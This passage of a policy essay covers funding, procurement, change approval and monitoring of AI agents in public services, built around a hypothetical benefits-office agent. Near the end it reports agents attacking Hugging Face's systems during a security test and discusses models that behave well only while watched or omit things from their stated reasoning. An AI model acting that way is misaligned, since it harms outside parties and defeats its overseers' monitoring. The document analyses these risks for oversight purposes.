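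Staged funding for live services combines the money for running a service already in use with the money for changing it. When the benefits office finds the wage error, it can pay an engineer from the same budget that pays for hosting, without writing a new business case. The funder and the office agree on measures of performance, and the next instalment depends on regular reviews of them. A team that keeps meeting its targets goes through a lighter approval process. That is reasonable for spending decisions, but a few good months are weak evidence that an agent is safe, as the arithmetic of clean records shows.

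Outcome-based portfolio funding pays for a group of projects under one multi-year business case. The business case sets the outcomes and the limits, and the department can move money between projects within them. For example, if the outcome is that claimants receive the right amount on time, the office could move money from its agent to its telephone line when the line turns out to help more people.

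The Review also proposes a fourth model, for replacing old technology and improving cyber security. A department decides how much risk it will accept, then bids for money to reduce that risk, even if the work saves no money. Of the four, this model comes closest to funding safety for its own sake, but it covers old and insecure systems rather than wrong decisions by new ones.

### What a pilot is worth

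Suppose the benefits office's £10m project is worth £20m if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the chance of success is 40%. If the funder pays the full amount at the start, the average result is

0.4 × £20m − £10m = −£2m

Now suppose the funder pays £0.5m for a pilot and holds back the other £9.5m. If the pilot reveals for certain whether the project would succeed, the funder pays the rest only in the good cases:

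−£0.5m + 0.4 × (£20m − £9.5m) = £3.7m

The £5.7m difference comes entirely from not spending £9.5m in the 60% of cases where the project would have failed, not from any improvement in the project.

Real pilots sometimes give wrong results. If half the bad projects also pass this one, the funder wastes £9.5m in 30% of all cases, so the average gain falls by £2.85m to £0.85m. The table shows the same calculation for ten projects.

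| | Funded at once | Pilot that is always right | Pilot that passes half the bad projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that go ahead | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Total spending | £100m | £43m | £71.5m |
| Value produced | £80m | £80m | £80m |
| Total gain | −£20m | £37m | £8.5m |
| Gain per project | −£2m | £3.7m | £0.85m |

If a pilot passed more than about 65% of the bad projects, the funder would lose money on average and would do better to reject every project. Stopping good projects is expensive too. If the pilot passes half the bad projects and fails one good project in five, almost none of the gain remains.

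The calculation assumes that the funder can stop the project at no cost. If stopping costs £3m in cancellation charges and redundancy pay, even a perfect pilot gains only £1.9m on average. The calculation also leaves out the time a pilot takes. If the £20m builds up evenly over five years and the agent has a fixed end date, a six-month pilot costs a successful project £2m in lost benefits. Staging then pays off only if the chance of success is below about 83%. That agrees with what the finance directors said about large programmes, at least for those that use familiar technology, but their view doesn't carry over to an agent that nobody has tried on real claimants.

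### The British pilots so far

The Review planned to launch one initiative under each of the first three models between April and June 2025. According to the UK government's online roadmap, work on the pilots began in September 2025, with participants including the technology department, the health service and the tax authority. In April 2026, the government added the new models to the online service that departments use to get spending approval.

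None of the progress reports includes a result from the pilots, so they show only that someone is trying the idea. The UK government's *Roadmap quarterly report* (2026), for January to March, has one general sentence about moving away from short-term, project-based investment. In *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?*, Trendall (2026) counts the launch of the pilots and the new approval service as progress, but does not report how many projects passed a review or lost their funding.

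GDS and the Treasury have promised to bring together evidence from the participating departments in December 2026, and to refine the models by March 2027. The UK government's roadmap already describes this evidence as demonstrating "the practical benefits being delivered" and helping to build confidence, even though the results are not in. The selection of projects could also make the models look better than they are. The Review planned to add volunteers, and to run a second round with finance teams that were willing to allocate money in this way. If these teams do well, it may be because they were better organised from the start.

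A comparison of the pilots with similar projects under the old process would be more convincing evidence. It would include how long approval took, how many projects the funder stopped, and what happened to users in both groups. The number of stopped projects matters most, because the whole gain in the worked example comes from stopping projects. If all the pilots received every instalment, either the departments chose unusually good projects or the gates had no effect.

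There is also some doubt about who will run the next round. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported in July that a reorganisation of ministries had raised questions about which ministry GDS would belong to.

### Pilots that did not grow

The UK has more experience with small AI trials than with new ways of paying for them. In May 2025 it launched the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, a portfolio of projects meant to show what works. The projects included tools to help with planning decisions, tax compliance, probation work and hospital discharges.

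The Government Digital Service (GDS) report *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (June 2026) says that departments could find useful applications and pilot them, but that expanding them was slow and took a lot of staff and money. Teams struggled to show value early on, ran into procurement constraints, and found that their data were not ready. Several departments also did similar work in parallel. GDS now plans to support a smaller number of large projects and to tackle shared obstacles centrally.

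The first of these difficulties is a problem for staged funding, which depends on early evidence of value. Suppose the benefits agent's main advantage is that fewer people appeal. Appeals take four months to decide, so a three-month pilot would end before the advantage could appear, and the funder might stop a good project. A funder who knows this may accept weaker evidence, such as the number of letters the agent has drafted, but then bad projects pass too.

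GDS's examples have this weakness. GDS reports that AI tools have summarised more than 150,000 meetings in the probation service. That figure measures use of the tools, but not how many summaries left out something a probation officer needed to know.

The plan to concentrate on fewer projects has advantages. If five departments each build software to check letters against the address register, four are probably wasting money. A shared tool would also give them comparable data. But ministers find it harder to stop one of three national programmes than one of 50 pilots, especially after announcing it, so a large programme needs stages at least as much as a small one. GDS's post doesn't mention any Exemplar that the government stopped or give any failure rates.

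### Other governments' methods

The UK government's Review describes several foreign reforms as models. New South Wales releases money in smaller amounts as projects progress towards agreed outcomes. It also pays for long-term teams, each responsible for a customer's whole route through a service, instead of projects that end after a few years. With such a team at the benefits office, the engineers who built the wage look-up would still be there when a claimant disputed the £1,200 demand.

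Since 2022, Estonia has released money in stages as projects demonstrate value. An assurance team in its central digital office supports the process, with the finance ministry as a partner. Estonia also includes maintenance in the original plan, at 20% of the capital cost over a system's five-year life. If the £10m were all capital cost, that would be £2m, or £400,000 a year. A project could still spend everything on the launch, but that would break its plan.

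US Department of Defense budgets traditionally separate development from operation, a division known as the "color of money". Software doesn't fit this division well, because repairing a live system involves both. The Army can now use research and development money for software indefinitely, and a pilot programme blurs the old categories further. A separate acquisition route lets managers move resources between buying, developing and maintaining software.

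These reforms solve different problems. New South Wales keeps staff in place, Estonia plans for maintenance, and the Department of Defense lets one budget pay for both building and repair. An office that runs an agent needs all three. But the Review doesn't report how often New South Wales or Estonia stopped a project, or how many faults the Army's software had before and after the change. It also chose these examples to support reforms it was recommending.

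The Review also describes the US Technology Modernization Fund, which gives federal agencies money to replace old systems, as a self-sustaining cycle in which savings repay the original investment. Brookings is less enthusiastic, noting that Congress added $1 billion to the initial $250 million, that applications require detailed plans for several years, and that uncertainty about repayment may put agencies off. The fund's authorisation also lapsed for two months before Congress renewed it. Repayment from savings suits safety work especially badly, because a check that prevents wrong demands may save claimants a great deal without saving the agency any money.

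New Jersey's situation is closer to the benefits office's. Its unemployment insurance team made improvements every few days during and after the pandemic. The state's chief innovation officer contrasted this with other states that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a single overhaul and left claimants as confused as before. The example is encouraging, although the Review's evidence comes from the state government itself.

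### Safety evidence at a funding gate

Officials wrote the Review to get better value for money and faster approvals, and its criteria for releasing money don't include harm to the people a service affects. The idea that its funding models could make agents safer is therefore an inference, though a fairly natural one, because a funder who can withhold £9.5m until a team shows savings can also withhold it until the team shows that its letters are correct.

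Suppose that, in the worked example, one in four successful projects saves the office £20m as planned but also costs claimants £20m in wrong demands, debts and lost time. These projects would pass a pilot that measures only savings. The average measured gain is still £3.7m, but it falls to £1.7m after subtracting the claimants' losses. If the office spends another £0.2m on checks that detect all the harmful projects, and the funder stops them, the true gain rises to £2.45m.

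The office's own accounts, however, leave out the claimants' losses, so the checks seem to reduce the gain from £3.7m to £2.45m. A funder who looks only at the accounts would conclude that the checks waste money. This is the main reason to include measures of harm in the gate as well as measures of benefit.

| Benefit the office hopes for | Way of achieving it that harms claimants | Harm measure for the gate |
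|---|---|---|
| Officers spend fewer hours on each case | They stop checking the agent's sums | Share of random awards that an independent calculation contradicts |
| The office recovers more overpayments | The agent demands money from people who don't owe it | Amount wrongly demanded |
| Fewer people telephone | People can't find the number | Share of recipients who misunderstand their letter, from a follow-up call |
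| Cases close sooner | The agent closes difficult cases too early | Share of closed cases that officers have to reopen |

Each project should have to pass both kinds of measure separately. If the funder combines them into one score, a large saving can offset many wrong demands, even though the saving and the demands go to different people.

A gate also has to come late enough for the evidence to exist. A three-month canary release with 300 cases a month produces only about 45 repayment proposals. If 5% are wrong and one in five of the people affected by those errors appeals, the funder would probably see no appeals at all. Collecting 300 proposals for officers to check would take 20 months. If the money runs out in March with the financial year, the funder has to decide without that evidence. A better rule would allow a third decision, to extend the current stage with enough money to continue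 but not to expand.

#### A monitoring budget that managers can't raid

The Review proposes combining money for running a service with money for improving it, and portfolio funding lets a department move money between projects. This flexibility helps the office pay for repairs quickly, but it also lets a manager take money from monitoring to pay for a new feature.

Halving the monthly sample of 200 random cases, for example, saves 25 hours of review, or £800 at £32 an hour, but raises the average delay in detecting serious errors from five months to ten. Nobody notices the longer delay at first, and a manager who looks at the raw error count may think the agent has improved, because reviewers find half as many errors as before.

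A protected budget would stop this. For the benefits agent, it might cover the random reviews, the roughly 52 hours a month spent on alarms, the AI grader, and an engineer to maintain the traces and tests. If the engineer costs £90,000 a year, the total is about £130,000 a year, or 6–7% of a £10m project spread over five years. The office would need the funder's permission to spend less than this on monitoring, but not to spend more.

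The protection matters most when the agent fails a gate, because withholding the next instalment could leave a faulty agent in use with nobody to watch it. The funder should instead stop paying for more users and new permissions, but keep paying for monitoring and repair until the office has fixed the agent or shut it down.

#### Money for stopping

Shutting down an agent costs money just when its funder has lost interest. If officers need half an hour to handle each of 10,000 cases a month by hand, the work takes 5,000 hours a month, or about 33 people. At £32 an hour, their time would cost £160,000 a month, so a three-month reserve would be £480,000. Unfinished cases and refunds would cost extra. Without a reserve, the head of the office may have to choose between letting a faulty agent continue and paying claimants late.

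Stopping a project also has to be bearable for its team. Under the Review's first model, the funder gives a stopped project's money to another one, so an engineer who reports that the agent misreads fortnightly wages could lose her job as a result. Guaranteeing the team other work would cost little compared with the £9.5m that an honest report can save.

Some official plans treat stopping a project as a normal decision. One of the Review's guiding principles is to stop work early when it would be a poor investment. The *Digital Reset Plan 2026* from New Zealand's Public Service Commission proposes to assess all digital projects, pause or retire those of low value, and give their resources to better ones. Both give value for money as the reason, and neither mentions a reserve for people who depend on a service that closes.

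Reporting requirements may not achieve much unless funding depends on meeting them. US agencies must report on testing, monitoring and appeals for AI that is the main basis for important decisions. Brookings found that more than 85% of these uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required information. A funder could withhold the next instalment until the agency provides the missing information. That would probably improve the reporting, but it would also encourage agencies to fill in the form without doing the work it describes, so someone would have to check a sample of the reports.

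### Good news at the showcase

Under the first model, funders release money after demonstrations, so people who depend on that money will demonstrate what works. Even an honest demonstration reveals little, because an agent that fails in 5% of cases has a 60% chance of handling ten random cases without a mistake. If the team picks the cases, the chance is close to 100%. This is how a pilot can pass half the bad projects, which in the worked example eliminates more than three quarters of the gain.

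The funder can make the showcase more informative by picking the cases itself, at random. The same agent would have less than a 1% chance of handling 100 random cases without a mistake. The team could still demonstrate whatever it liked, but funding would depend on the agent's results on the random cases.

Someone other than the team and its sponsor should judge the results. In the UK, the Evaluation Task Force (2026), a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, could do some of this. It helps departments evaluate programmes so that the government can decide whether to continue, expand, change or stop them. But under the Review's plans, it would advise on only a few expensive digital investments. At most gates, the department that asked for the money would supply the evidence without the unit's help.

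The comparison with investors only goes so far, as Public Digital also warns. A venture capitalist can accept nine failures if the tenth company becomes very valuable, but another department's successful chatbot doesn't compensate a claimant who loses her rent money because of a wrong demand.

### Teams that live from gate to gate

If a team faces a funding decision every three months and has a 90% chance of passing each one, it has a 66% chance of lasting the year. Good engineers may leave before they find out whether the funding will continue. If they do, the office loses the people who know why the wage look-up works as it does, and monitoring suffers along with the team's other work. Quarterly decisions also take up eight weeks a year if the team spends two weeks preparing for each one.

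The solution is to fund the team steadily and the agent's growth in stages. Government Digital Service's *Our roadmap for modern digital government* (2026) sets out plans to replace short funding cycles with continuous funding for lasting teams. The Review gives the example of GOV.UK Notify, which sends messages for public bodies. Continuous funding allowed its team to react quickly to the pandemic and send millions of notifications.

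Gates work because a team can lose its funding. Steady funding weakens that threat, since a permanent team can always find another improvement to make. The benefits office would therefore need to separate the decision about the agent from the decision about the team. The funder should ask at every gate whether claimants are better off with the agent. The office could ask once every few years whether it still needs people who can build and check such software. If claimants were not better off, the agent would be shut down and the team would move to other work.

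### Parliament's control of spending

Legislatures approve spending for stated purposes, and they track it partly by separating capital from day-to-day spending. Portfolio funding lets officials move money between projects after the vote, and staged funding leaves open which projects will exist at the end of the year. A member of parliament could object that she is being asked to approve £100m for ten agents without knowing how many will go ahead.

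The present system also gives limited control over spending. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that digital spending of £26 billion a year is scattered across departments and too opaque for proper accountability. A business case with precise figures for the fourth year looks more controllable than a staged one, but if those figures are guesses, approving them gives parliament little control over what is actually spent.

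Publishing the gates could give legislators more information than they have now. Parliament would approve maximum funding for the whole portfolio and minimum funding for monitoring. The department would then publish each gate's criteria before the stage began. Afterwards, it would publish the results, the decision and any money it had moved. The committee has asked for less detail, namely annual disclosure of digital spending by every department and annual reports on its performance.

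Current plans mainly give more information to the executive. The UK government wants the Treasury to be able to follow departments' finances and performance in near real time by October 2028. Departments were due to start sharing annual performance data with one another in August 2026, but Trendall found it unclear whether the public would see the data. If the benefits office moved £100,000 from monitoring to new features, the Treasury might know within days, but a parliamentary committee that received only the annual total would not see the change.

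## Contracts and approvals for systems that keep changing

When the benefits office buys its agent, it signs a contract for a product that will change. Over a three-year term, the supplier will probably replace the model several times, and the office itself will change instructions, tools and permissions. Official approvals have the same problem, because the people who grant them examine one version. Requiring a new contract or approval for every change could mean that repairing the wage look-up takes months instead of days, but never requiring one could let the supplier deliver a different product under the old name.

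### Who can see what

Suppose the office deals with one supplier, which runs the agent on a model it rents from a developer. The office, the supplier and the developer each have information the others need.

| Information | Who usually has it | Contract term that shares it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did in a case | The supplier | Export of full traces to the office within a day |
| Updates to the model | The developer | Notice before each change, passed on by the supplier |
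| The same fault at other customers | The supplier or the developer | Incident reports to all customers |
| Failed tests | The supplier | A right to see results and run independent tests |
| Complaints, appeals and corrected awards | The office | Regular reports to the supplier, without claimants' names |

In the last row, the information goes to the supplier instead of coming from it. A supplier that never hears about upheld appeals can't learn that its agent misreads fortnightly pay.

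Rao and colleagues count poor sharing of information about data, model components and incidents among the barriers to monitoring. A customer's contract with its supplier solves only part of this problem. The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that a supplier that builds its product on another developer's model may depend on that developer to learn about changes and security incidents. The supplier therefore needs matching terms in its own contract with the developer so that it can notify the customer.

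Notice of a new model helps little unless the office can keep using the old one while it tests. Suppose the regression suite and shadow mode take two weeks, and the canary release needs 630 cases at 300 a month, so the whole process takes about two and a half months. With 30 days' notice, the office would get through only about 150 canary cases, and even if all of them went well, the failure rate could still be 2%. Three months of overlap is a more realistic minimum, and the office needs longer if it may have to find another supplier. The contract should make an exception for urgent security repairs, so that the office doesn't have to keep running a version with a known vulnerability.

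### A new American contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, issued a standard contract clause for large language models on 28 September 2026, effective 19 October. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers agentic systems and overrides any conflicting terms of service, including terms a user accepts by clicking. Without that rule, an agency that had negotiated three months' notice of changes could lose it when an employee clicked "accept" on the vendor's terms.

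The clause helps with monitoring, but its main purpose is to protect government data. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes a requirement that systems with agentic steps summarize the steps they record, partly through a machine-readable audit trail. A summary could leave out details such as the period code behind the £600 error, so an agency that wants raw tool results should ask for them separately.

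It is also unclear who owns parts of a trace. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the final text excludes metadata and logs from "Data Outputs", one of the two kinds of protected government data. The claimant's message and the agent's letter would belong to the government, but a supplier might claim the timestamps, version numbers and records of denied permissions.

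Contractors must report a material violation of the clause, or a security incident that may affect government data, within 72 hours. The wage error is neither, and it involved no data leak or attacker, so a supplier that discovered the fault at another agency could stay silent without breaking this rule. The benefits office would need its own definition of an incident, such as any fault that may have caused wrong decisions in more than five cases.

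Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government may suspend use of a system at any time and carry out its own assessments. Ending a contract is more complicated because the contractor must then delete government data unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. If a claimant's appeal is still open, deletion could destroy the evidence she needs. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* states that AI materials, including audit trails, can become federal records if an agency relies on them in making decisions, and agencies may dispose of records only under an approved schedule. An office should therefore export its traces in a format that its next supplier can read, and check that the exported files open, before it allows the old supplier to delete anything.

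### What US agencies must buy and what they must monitor

GSA's clause adds to general rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to older contracts that agencies renew after that date.

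It requires contracts to let agencies evaluate a system regularly, for example every quarter. Agencies must choose their own test data, which should resemble real cases and stay hidden from the vendor. The vendor must provide the access and time needed for testing, and the contract can't forbid an agency from sharing the results internally. These terms would let the benefits office test each new version on its held-out cases of fortnightly pay.

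The terms on changes are weaker. OMB only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor go back to the previous version if it doesn't. Agencies should also consider asking for notice of new AI features. An agency can therefore comply with M-25-22 and still find out about a new model on the day it starts handling claims. GSA's clause requires notice of model changes, which reduces this risk for the purchases it covers. M-25-22 also exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, so an agent added to an ordinary office suite could escape these rules.

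A companion memorandum, M-25-21, sets out what agencies must do once a system is in use. In OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the stricter requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that this includes decisions about whether people remain eligible for benefits. (The memorandum binds federal agencies, so it wouldn't directly apply to a state unemployment office.)

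For high-impact uses, agencies must carry out ongoing monitoring through testing and periodic human review, where feasible. The monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system, and changes to its context or data. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they met the minimum requirements, and must safely stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet them. They must also plan for reassessment after a "significant modification", which OMB defines as a change that makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. This is a sensible test for an agent because even a small change, such as one new line in its standing instructions, can make earlier evaluations misleading.

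An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, but has to justify each waiver in writing, recertify it every year and publish a summary. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the officer certifies them, although the agency should still apply the requirements where practicable. OMB doesn't set a maximum number of cases or months for a pilot, so the benefits agent's canary release might be exempt even though it sends real letters to 300 claimants a month.

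Whether a use is high-impact can also depend on how carefully people review the AI's output. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, applied the OMB test to hiring. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, OPM generally doesn't consider AI output a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the underlying record, but the use is high-impact if officials only ratify the output. By that reasoning, a benefits agent could become high-impact without a software change because officers began approving its proposals in nine seconds. An agency that relies on human review to avoid the high-impact label should therefore monitor the reviews, too.

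OPM was still applying M-25-21 that August, and neither memorandum seems to have been formally amended by October 2026. But OMB has added to the buying rules. Lawfare describes later guidance that requires agencies to ask vendors of large language models for acceptable use policies, model or system cards, and a way to report certain faulty outputs. For some uses, agencies may also request details of system prompts and safety filters. The guidance is meant to enforce two principles about truthful and politically neutral output, but a system prompt is also useful for finding out why an agent's writing has changed.

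### Approving a change before it happens

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further than most regulators in approving changes in advance. A manufacturer that applies to sell a medical device with AI software can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. Ropes & Gray (2024) consider this particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time. The current version of the guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which asks for three things:

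- A description of the planned modifications. They should be few, specific and possible to test.
- A protocol for developing, validating and introducing them. It covers the data, any retraining, the performance the new version must reach, and how users will learn about the update.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.

Suppose a firm sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans from two makes of scanner, and plans to add a third. Its protocol might require 500 scans from the new machine, labelled by three radiologists who haven't seen the software's output, and set a minimum share of strokes that the software must detect. Under the plan, the firm can release the retrained version if it reaches that minimum, but not otherwise.

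A plan can't turn the stroke detector into a tool that recommends treatment, because the modified device has to keep its intended use. The guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Changes outside the plan go through the FDA's ordinary rules, and the manufacturer can't expand the plan on its own.

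An official who approves government AI agents could use the same method, even though these agents don't need FDA approval. It would suit some changes to the benefits agent much better than others.

| Change | Could a plan cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New benefit rates every April | Yes | Officers can work out the correct sums in advance |
| The wage look-up gives the pay period in words | Yes, if the plan covers changes to tool formats | An engineer can test every period code |
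| A new line in the instructions | Only with a broad retest | It enters every run, with effects nobody can list |
| A new model | Only in part | The office can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet |
| Permission to order repayments | No | It changes what the agent is for |

The stroke detector gives one kind of answer, which radiologists can check. The benefits agent chooses among many sequences of tool calls and writes a different letter each time, so no list of performance figures describes everything it might do. Combinations of changes are also hard to assess, as OpenAI found with the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. A plan with ten independent changes allows more than 1,000 combinations, including 45 pairs.

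An official could instead approve limits and a procedure for changes. The approval might let the office replace the model if the agent's permissions stay the same, the new version passes hidden tests, no more than two of 630 canary cases fail, and the old version remains available for three months. This would cover models that don't exist yet. But the official would no longer judge each change, and almost any model could pass a weak set of tests.

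### The European Union's duties after sale

The European Union's AI Act accounts for changes to high-risk systems after sale. AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits counts as high-risk, so an office in an EU country would have to follow the Act's high-risk rules if it bought the benefits agent. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

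Article 72 of the EU AI Act makes the provider, usually the firm that developed the system or sells it under its own name, responsible for monitoring after sale. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Deployers may supply the data. The provider must also include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation, so authorities can check whether it measured what it promised to.

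Deployers also have duties under Article 26. The benefits office would have to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the system, and pass relevant information to the provider. If the office had reason to think the agent posed a risk even when used as instructed, it would have to suspend the agent and inform the provider and the authorities. It would also have to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months may be too short, because a fault that affects one case in 1,000 has a 30% chance of staying out of a random 2% sample for longer than that, and by then the office could have deleted the first traces that show it.

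Article 25 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, except for some free and open-source components. This would help the benefits office's supplier get the matching terms it needs from its model developer.

A "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment. It is a change after sale that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications. This resembles the FDA's plan, but the oversight is much different, because the FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan, whereas the provider of a benefits system carries out the assessment itself,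 without an outside body.

Responsibility can also move from the supplier to the office using the agent. Suppose a supplier sells an agent for drafting general letters, and the office gives it tools to calculate and reclaim overpayments. This changes the agent's purpose to a high-risk one, so under Article 25 the office becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties, including monitoring under Article 72. Since a permission that takes an engineer five minutes to grant could create years of legal obligations, there is good reason to include lawyers among those who approve a new rollout stage.

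### Who should judge a change

In April 2019, Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, called for a framework that would let the algorithms in AI devices improve from experience in real use while the FDA continued to ensure that they were safe and effective. The agency had so far authorised AI devices with fixed algorithms. Under that approach, a manufacturer that found a fault or a better method could face another review before patients benefited from the change.

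Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith questioned a more radical version of this idea in October 2018. The FDA was testing a precertification programme, which would have assessed software companies' general quality and then reviewed their individual products less closely. The senators asked what legal authority the agency had for this and how it would protect patients. The FDA ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that such an approach would need new legislation. Congress authorised predetermined change control plans later that year, so the senators' legal objection doesn't apply to them. The concern about who does the judging still applies, because the manufacturer runs the tests and decides whether a change has passed.

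Agencies classify their own systems under M-25-21, which has raised a similar worry. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology said influential hiring tools might not be labeled high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

The harm a delay causes depends on whether the office can stop the fault in the meantime. The wage error caused about 40 excessive demands in three months. If an outside review of the repair took another three months and the agent kept working as before, about 40 more people would receive excessive demands. If one repair in ten introduced a new fault that harmed 100 people a month for two months before the office found it, releasing the repair at once would harm 20 people on average. A review that caught half of these faults would spare ten people on average, but the delay would lead to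 about 40 excessive demands.

But the duty manager has already removed the agent's permission to propose these repayments, so the review takes officers' time but causes no more wrong demands, and the ten people it spares are a clear gain. The argument for speed is much stronger when the only way to stop a fault is to stop payments that people live on. An approval system could reflect this difference by always allowing immediate restrictions and rollbacks, and requiring more evidence before restoring the agent's permission.

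An approving body that approves changes in advance can still do some of the judging itself. It could keep a hidden set of test cases, as M-25-22 already asks agencies to do with vendors, and require the firm to report every attempt, because otherwise the firm could keep submitting versions until one passed by luck. The approving body would need staff who can write good tests and replace any that become known. Without them, it will probably use the firm's tests, and the firm will again be judging itself.

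## Harms that cannot be corrected after the fact

A rollback can't recall a letter that has told a violent man where his former partner lives. Monitoring, rollbacks and repairs all begin after an agent has acted, so learning from use protects people only under four conditions:

1. Someone who can stop the agent sees the harm.
2. Small harms arrive before large ones.
3. The office can repair the harm.
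4. The office notices it before it spreads.

A rough formula shows how these conditions combine:

remaining harm = people affected per hour × hours until the agent stops × harm per person × share of the harm that nobody can repair

Other errors are much worse by this measure than the wage error, which was fairly mild. It led to about 13 excessive demands a month, and the office could refund the money.

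### A leaked file

Suppose the benefits agent attaches the wrong spreadsheet to an email and sends 400 claimants' addresses to an employer. An officer notices within a minute, but nobody can take the addresses back. Even if the employer promises to delete the file, the office can't check whether anyone copied it first.

The office can still warn people if it acts quickly. A claimant in hiding can go to a shelter tonight if someone phones her this afternoon. Public bodies are often much slower. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits and runs public health insurance. Over seven years, the agency reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator, 117 of them at least 50 days after learning of the breach. The audit was not about AI agents, and telling a regulator is different from warning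 the people affected. But an office that needs seven weeks to file a report probably won't reach 400 claimants in an afternoon. It would do better to have its mail software block any attachment that contains more than one claimant's data.

### A wrongly stopped benefit

Suppose the office lets the agent stop payments to people who don't answer a letter. It stops 300 a month, 20 of them wrongly because the letter went to an old address. Each of the 20 loses £900 a month. They notice on payday, but the office sees only a slightly longer phone queue. Reviewers who read a random 2% of cases would find one of these errors every two and a half months on average, after about 50 people had lost their income.

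The office can then pay the arrears, and its accounts will show the error as corrected, but the payment doesn't return a flat to someone whose landlord has evicted her, or cover the interest on a loan she took out to buy food.

A two-week delay before stopping each person's payments would give people time to object. If the other 280 people have lost their entitlement, paying them for those two weeks costs £126,000 a month, unless the office recovers the money. An officer would need about 75 hours to phone all 300 people first, which would cost £2,400. The office could phone everyone and use the delay only for those who don't answer.

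### A mass error made in minutes

The agent normally handles about 60 cases per working hour, so a new fault affects few cases at first. But if an engineer gives it a tool for sending letters in bulk, it could send 10,000 incorrect letters in ten minutes. A canary release doesn't prevent this, because it limits the number of cases the agent receives, not the number of records its tools can reach.

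The closest real example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked it while they were supposed to be solving a cybersecurity test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The blogger Philipp Dubach added up Hugging Face's daily figures and got 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour.

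OpenAI has since introduced a rule that responders to its most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). This default is sensible because responders pause when in doubt. But at the average pace of the July attack, agents would take about 80 more actions in that time, and the bulk-mail accident would be over. OpenAI wants shutdowns for severe problems to become fully automatic. The benefits office can start with a simpler measure, capping the mail system at 100 letters an hour, which would limit the damage in half an hour to 50 letters.

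### A system that behaves well only while watched

Monitoring relies on observed behaviour being typical of unobserved behaviour. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is one reason to doubt this. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that some behaviour appears only over time, and that future models may learn to leave things out of their stated reasoning. A reviewer could then read an entire trace without finding the problem.

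An agent can behave differently in a new setting without being deceptive. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of cybersecurity test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The benefits office should therefore be careful about relying on a clean record from one setting when it moves the agent to another. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean cases put the failure rate below about 0.1%, but if the new setting raised the rate a hundredfold, the limit would be about 10%.

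The office can choose its sample after the agent has finished its cases, which makes the checks harder to anticipate, and it can use evidence the agent can't influence, such as returned letters. These checks would still fail against an agent that behaved well for a year and then misused a new permission on the first day it had it. The year's records would contain no failures, so the office's protection would depend on how much damage the permission allowed.

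### How long discovery took in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how long even an expert organisation can take to notice that a model has misbehaved. All of them happened while developers were testing or training models, not while customers were using them, and OpenAI's models were running without the full safeguards of its public products. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often deployed agents misbehave.

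OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the attack lasted until 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on 19 July and linked the attack to its agents the next day, nine days after they entered.

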